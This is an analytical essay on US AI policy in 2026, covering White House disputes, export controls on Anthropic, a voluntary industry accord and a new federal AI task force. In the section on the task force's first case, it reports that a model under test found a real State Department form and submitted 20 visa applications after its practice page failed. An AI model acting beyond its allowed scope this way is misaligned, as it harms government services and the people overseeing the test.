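Officials spent months preparing an executive order that would have tightened the review of new models. According to the New York Times, which Platformer quotes, they were considering a formal government review process, perhaps like the one Britain was developing. In May Sacks called Trump, who dropped the order at the last minute. This surprised and angered Wiles and Bessent. They eventually persuaded Trump to sign a much reduced version, according to the Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

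Trump signed the order on 2 June. Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, on the legal site Lawfare, that the text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May. Politico may have obtained a version that officials had already weakened after the call, or the call may have changed less than the Journal's sources thought, since people who lose an argument tend to remember the lost draft as better than it was. The effect of Sacks's call will be hard to measure unless someone publishes an earlier draft.

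The signed order appeals to both sides. In the text published by the White House, Trump refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but also says that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations" that agencies must address together. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as the next step after scrapping Biden's "overreaching and harmful" policies.

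Nobody has reported what Sacks said on the telephone. His public objections in 2026 were not about timelines. Curi describes him as wary of a slowdown in model development and of new rules that would reduce competition among the leading companies. Reduced competition was also his main worry in 2025, when he warned that a few companies might join with the state to control AI. In September he told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He could have opposed the order on these grounds even if he had come to expect AGI by 2028.

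### Export controls on Anthropic's models

In June Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls, and the dispute led to the takedown of its Mythos and Fable models. Axios described the controls as in effect a licensing regime that might later cover other laboratories. A sudden licence requirement can badly damage a company that sells access to a model over the internet, because its customers are in many countries. Commerce later relaxed the controls.

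Biden never did anything this forceful to an American AI company. His 2023 order required companies to report their training runs, but not to get permission before releasing a model. His diffusion rule would have limited exports of model weights, but Trump's officials dropped it before companies had to comply. Lutnick became the first Commerce Secretary to restrict an American AI company in this way, though in 2025 he had promised that innovators would "no longer be limited" by safety standards.

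Krishnan was still senior AI adviser when Lutnick sent the letter. Sacks's post no longer existed in its old form, but Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing the work Sacks and Krishnan had begun, including the push for a federal law to override state AI rules. So the toughest measure of the year came while one of the two sceptics and a sympathiser of the other were in government. Lutnick may have succeeded because he used his own department's powers, whereas the May order needed Trump's signature.

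One senior official praised Lutnick to Axios for "fixing a problem" and "not being a problem". Lutnick had reportedly been in trouble before for going off message on television. No account suggests that he had changed his mind about when AGI would arrive.

### "Hoax"

Wiles, Bessent and other officials met almost every day for months to discuss safeguards, but they struggled to convince Trump that AI carried serious risks. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), a secondary account, reports that he dismissed warnings that AI could wipe out humanity as a "hoax". He then wrote in mid-September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*). A few hours later he phoned an *All-In* podcast event, where Sacks was on stage and Jensen Huang was also taking part,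 and spoke to the audience over the loudspeaker.

He also rejected a plan from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an industry-funded standards body. Huang, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, each objected directly to Trump. They worried that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would control the body, according to 聯合新聞網. Musk had just endorsed Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace, so he evidently saw no conflict between wanting restraint and opposing this particular body to enforce it. Some officials were so frustrated with Sacks that they privately looked into whether he stood to profit from blocking regulation. The reports do not include any findings.

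Trump calls extinction warnings a hoax, but he may still expect AGI soon. Business Today reported him saying that the technology is "far bigger than the internet" and bigger than the Industrial Revolution. His views are closest to those of Avery, the invented official who expected AGI in three years and thought its hazards would be ordinary, though Trump has given no date.

### The accord of 29 September

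On 29 September Trump had lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders, and he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on frontier models and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, though Trump calls it "morally binding". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

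Officials have suggested that securities law could also give the promises legal force. Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office and helps lead Trump's new AI task force, told Curi that audits and direct reports to company boards would have serious consequences under that law. A company that tells investors that auditors check its models, and then ignores what the auditors find, could face lawsuits from shareholders. Anthropic filed for a public share sale in October, so this pressure is real. But securities law protects investors, so if an AI agent damages a hospital's computers and the developer's share price doesn't fall, the shareholders have no loss to sue over.

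The administration has not said how it will check that companies keep their promises. Curi thinks it is unclear whether Americans who are anxious about AI will be satisfied without new laws.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the accord, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. It would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its vice-chairs are Kupor, Emil Michael, who oversees research at the Department of War, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to make recommendations (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026), so they are due on 12 February 2027. The Force did not discuss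 any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

The Force commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks, who called the alarm a panic, co-chairs that council, so he will help write it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists him as an outside participant in the Force, along with former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. The Force's own report must cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation.

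The Force's first case involved a model that Anthropic was testing by having it fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported this to the government, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

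In an interview reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He said the Force was considering requiring companies to report such incidents, and it told AI developers that they must disclose them immediately. Michael is designing the reporting system.

### Events since mid-October

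Companies still have no general federal duty to report incidents, though a California law, SB 53, has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the government's cyber security agency, CISA, published voluntary practices for handling incidents. As of 30 November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report at the federal level, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Democrats in Congress have criticised the Force for this kind of weakness, and Representative Lori Trahan said that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Without a law behind it, the next president could abolish the whole arrangement as quickly as Trump abolished Biden's order.

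The government acted on narrower dangers in the meantime. By late November, according to Zvi's *AI #196*, it had a national policy on screening orders for DNA and RNA, which is meant to stop people from ordering the ingredients of a pathogen. In early December the national cyber director's office, the National Security Agency and CISA issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cyber security. The government and eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, urged a rapid move to encryption that could withstand quantum computers. Zvi's *AI #197* linked the news to the way AI keeps gaining abilities that nobody planned for, but cautioned that the situation was not yet clear.

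The other big change was November's limits on remote access to chips.

### Where the senior officials stand

| Person | Danger they have talked about | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Calls extinction warnings a "hoax" | Companies to police themselves |
| Scott Bessent | AI cyber attacks on banks | Government review of models |
| Susie Wiles | Receptive to Bessent's worry | Some oversight, including reviews |
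| Sean Cairncross, national cyber director | Cyber security | More review, but less of a role for the Treasury |
| Howard Lutnick | In June, Anthropic's models | Licences for Anthropic's models, after opposing "these standards" in 2025 |
| Jay Clayton | AI systems that hack websites | Companies to report incidents and repair the harm |
| Scott Kupor | Public anxiety | No fixed rules that soon go out of date |
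| Emil Michael | None prominently | No slowdown; early warnings from companies |
| Michael Kratsios | Harmful uses of AI | Testing at home, no new international bodies |
| David Sacks | Calls the fear a "panic" | Developers to keep their own systems safe |

None of these officials is on record with a date or a probability for AGI. They mainly disagree about how far the government should oversee AI companies, and most of those who want more oversight point to what AI can already do. Kupor said there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the need to win. They probably do agree on that, but most of their arguments are about other questions.

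Officials also don't fit neatly into the two camps. In June Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, and Bessent's allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. By September Cairncross and Bessent were both pressing Trump for stronger oversight. Michael, whom Curi places on the sceptical side with Sacks, is building the system through which companies will report their failures.

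Kratsios's emphasis seems to have shifted as well. In September 2025 he warned the United Nations Security Council against a fixation on "so-called existential risk". A year later he still opposed new international governance there, but he also pointed to American work on testing models, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026). This need not mean he had changed his mind about AGI, because the American testing programme had grown between the two speeches.

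### Alarm about more than cyber attacks

Cyber attacks alarmed officials in April, but by autumn officials had other worries too. Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), summarising the New York Times, describes a private debate about whether AI could destabilise the economy. The risk report that the Force commissioned will cover cyber security, biological threats, and "model control and accountability".

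Model control is the subject closest to the worries of people who expect AGI. Biden's 2024 memorandum asked for tests of whether models would carry out malicious behaviour autonomously. In 2025 Lutnick left autonomy off CAISI's list in favour of "demonstrable risks". Autonomy had become a demonstrable risk by the summer of 2026, when AI agents misbehaved in several incidents and one filed visa applications with the State Department.

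An official can demand that a company control such an agent because of what has already happened, without holding any view about AI in 2028. But the same incidents could also have changed his expectations. Someone who sees an agent find its own way around a failed web page may reasonably conclude that AI will soon manage longer tasks without help. Officials may therefore have moved toward shorter timelines during 2026 without telling anyone. Their policies don't show whether they did, because fear of existing agents is enough to explain them.

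### The new official word

Trump's order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" does not supply the missing evidence, because it describes products already on sale and contains no forecast that machines will surpass people. In the full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, Trump says that today's frontier systems "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence".

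The most likely reason for the new name is AI's poor public image. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI, and 73 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The Straits Times describes the new name as part of an effort to repair that image after voters made their dislike of AI clear in November's midterm elections. Trump told reporters that "artificial intelligence" was "like fake news", which suggests that he mostly objects to the word "artificial".

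Use of the term "SI" is even less useful as evidence of someone's timeline when they are compelled to use it, and the pressure extends beyond federal staff. On 8 October Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event, but that is no reason to think his timeline had shortened.

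One part of the order could produce better evidence. Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to send Trump a proposed legal definition of "super intelligence" that reflected the abilities the order describes. If his definition covers only systems that outperform people across many fields, he will have had to describe what such systems can do and perhaps say which ones exist. Repeating the old definition of AI would not show what he expects. The order doesn't require Kratsios to publish his proposal, and only Congress can change the law.

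### How the rival explanations did

| Explanation | What fits it in 2026 | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about AGI | More model reviews and tighter chip rules after the sceptics left | No official gave AGI as a reason, and Trump still dismissed the danger |
| Nvidia's access | Trump rejected the standards body that Huang opposed | Model reviews spread, though they don't affect Nvidia's sales |
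| Trade with China | Lutnick warned that chip curbs would start a trade war | The chip rule came out three days before Trump met Xi |
| Party and ideology | Nearly everything stayed voluntary | Commerce imposed licences on an American company |
| Lost expertise | Trump dropped an order and then signed another within weeks, and CAISSI has no permanent head | Policy tightened without new specialists |
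| Continuity | The reviews resemble Biden's | The June controls on Anthropic went further than Biden had |

Belief is the only one of these explanations that predicted both more testing and tighter chip limits, which counts in its favour. But the beliefs that officials demonstrably changed were about the danger of existing systems. Bessent pressed for model reviews when he became frightened for the banks. This is good evidence that beliefs about AI can change policy, but not that beliefs about AGI did.

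Party politics may also have favoured action on AI risk, contrary to what Republicans' 2024 promises suggested. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterms, when most voters wanted stricter rules. Even if he thought the risks were a hoax, he could have wanted to be seen doing something about them, and a voluntary accord and a task force were easy ways to do that. An Anthropic engineer's resignation and public warnings had also put AI in the news that month. Any of these could have prompted the September measures, and the timing doesn't show which did.

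### Separating the departures from the shock

A clean test would compare what the government did about Mythos when Sacks and Krishnan were in office with what it did when they weren't. Most of the necessary comparisons are missing:

| | Before Mythos | After Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks and Krishnan both in office | 2025: less regulation, more chip sales | Never happened |
| Sacks out, Krishnan in | A few weeks in spring 2026 | Wider reviews, the June order, controls on Anthropic |
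| Both out | Never happened | The accord, the Force, the chip rule of November |

The effect of Krishnan's departure is the easiest to judge, and there is no sign that it caused policy to tighten. Model reviews spread, Trump signed the June order, and Commerce restricted Anthropic before he left. The measures on models after that were mostly voluntary. Krishnan evidently could not prevent tighter policy, though he might have softened some of the spring measures, which would be hard to detect from outside.

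The effect of Sacks's departure is harder to judge. It came within a few weeks of the alarm over Mythos, so nobody can say what policy would have looked like if he had left and no frightening model had appeared. In May, Bessent and Wiles were already alarmed and months of work had gone into the order, yet Sacks persuaded Trump by telephone to drop it. Mythos alone was therefore not enough to bring in the stronger order, and someone with Sacks's views could still affect a decision. If he had stayed as czar, he would have seen drafts earlier and might not have needed to call at the last minute.

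The call also shows that Sacks's title mattered little compared with his access to the president. If his influence had come mainly from his office, losing it should have weakened him more. On this evidence, his departure was a smaller change than a list of dates suggests, so any effect it had would be harder to see.

On chips, Platformer predicted in May that the declining influence of people like Sacks, who had argued for looser chip controls, would probably lead to a push for tighter ones. Trump reportedly approved action against chip diversion that same month, and the rule came out in November. But Mythos could have produced the same push. Officials who had just learned that an American model could find flaws in a bank's software would have had a new reason to worry that a Chinese company with enough chips might build one that could too. Sacks's departure and the concern raised by Mythos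 both made tighter controls more likely, and they came at almost the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.
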